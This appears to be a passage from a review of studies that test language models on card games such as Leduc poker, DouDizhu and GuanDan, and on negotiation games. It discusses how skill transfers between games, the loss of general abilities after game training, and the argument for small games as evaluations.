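Wang and colleagues conclude that learning one game helps with others that have similar rules. The poker results support this, but learning GuanDan helped with DouDizhu far more than the reverse, so similar rules can't be the whole explanation.

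After training on Leduc poker, all three models scored slightly lower at Gin Rummy. The drops are small enough to be chance, since each test had only 100 games, but there is no sign of the benefit we would expect if the training had taught a general ability to reason about hidden cards. Training on Gin Rummy clearly made the models worse at DouDizhu.

Some of the apparent skill in these tests may not depend on the cards a model holds. Training each of the three models separately on five games other than poker produced 15 versions, 12 of which scored exactly 0.637 in Leduc poker. The most likely explanation is that all 12 followed the same fixed pattern regardless of their cards, as some of Kingston and colleagues' models did in Kuhn poker. Their score was still more than twice GPT-4o mini's 0.30.

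The researchers report that training on a mixture of all eight games helped with DouDizhu and GuanDan but hurt the other six. Their figures are more mixed. Compared with training on one game, scores fell for all three models in mahjong, Gin Rummy and limit hold'em, didn't change in Leduc poker, and rose for two of the three models in Uno. The mixture also contained fewer examples of each game, such as 50,000 for Gin Rummy instead of 400,000, so a lower score may not mean that the games interfered with each other.

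**What happened to other abilities.** Learning the card games made the models worse at ordinary tests. The researchers then trained them on a further 60,000 examples of general knowledge, mathematics and coding, along with 8,000 from the games:

| Test | Model | Before | After card games | After general training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Llama | 48.0 | 44.7 | 45.2 |
| | GLM | 48.0 | 35.1 | 31.8 |
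| Mathematics (Math-500) | Llama | 46.6 | 35.2 | 47.2 |
| | GLM | 52.4 | 37.2 | 41.0 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | Llama | 70.7 | 61.0 | 65.2 |
| | GLM | 76.2 | 39.6 | 68.9 |

The extra training restored Llama's mathematics score and much of GLM's coding score, while game play stayed about the same. But GLM's knowledge score fell further, and both models became worse at following instructions. These models became better at playing cards without becoming better at reasoning in general.

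That may result from the method, since copying moves gives a model no practice in explaining or working them out. But training by trial and error can have narrow effects too. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models that way on one of four multi-turn games and tested them on the others. Most of the improvement was in the game they had practised, and training on a game about crossing a frozen lake made one model worse at the number puzzle 2048.

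*Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) found more transfer between games played in conversation. Training on a different game sometimes helped more than training on the game itself, and games about exploring a space helped most. But comparing how training had changed the models was almost useless for predicting which games would help each other, so evaluators have to test whether a skill carries over.

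### Links to negotiation and other work

In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), models bargained over the price of an item. Models with higher scores on standard tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics generally got better prices, though there were exceptions. This fits the idea that general ability explains much of a model's success in games.

*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) compared game results with 20 established tests and found that scores in different games were related to different abilities. Scores in Tetris and 2048, for example, were closely related to scores on tests of pattern recognition. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) found a strong correlation between models' scores on 1,000 visual game problems and 400 problems based on real scenes. This result is encouraging for using games to test visual reasoning, but the benchmark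 doesn't involve an opponent.

Results about negotiation can also depend on the choice of model and the software setup. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports this from an attempt to reproduce an earlier negotiation test.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun first reported a correlation of −0.95 between models' skill at understanding a partner and their skill at outwitting an opponent, which suggested a trade-off between the two. After they removed the replies that their program had filled in, only four models had usable scores for both skills. The correlation was then −0.36, with an interval from −0.96 to +0.85. They withdrew the claim and concluded that their data couldn't show whether the trade-off exists.

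### The case for small games

Defenders can accept all of this and still argue that small games are among the best tests available. An evaluator can replay the same deal with one thing changed, such as whether the agent knows its opponent's strategy. Nobody can rerun a real negotiation with the same people and the same history. In a solved game, the evaluator can also calculate how much each decision lowered the agent's expected score, without using another model to grade it.

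Some failures would matter almost anywhere. GPT-5.3 sometimes misread its cards in Provost and colleagues' poker test, and a model that makes similar mistakes with a contract could agree to the wrong terms. In Shadarevian and colleagues' negotiation, players sometimes accepted a deal worth less to them than walking away, and all but one of those deals came from the five weaker models. That is a reason to be wary of using such a model as a negotiator, even without a theory of how games relate to business.

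A failure needs the same scrutiny as a success, because a reply limit or a badly worded rule can cause it. It may also disappear when the agent has better tools. The models that lost every game of Connect Four to a search program had to choose their moves without tools, and an agent that could write and run its own search might have won. But if the prompt is clear, the reply is valid and the agent has the tools it would have in real use, a basic mistake in a small game is a good reason to look for the same mistake elsewhere.
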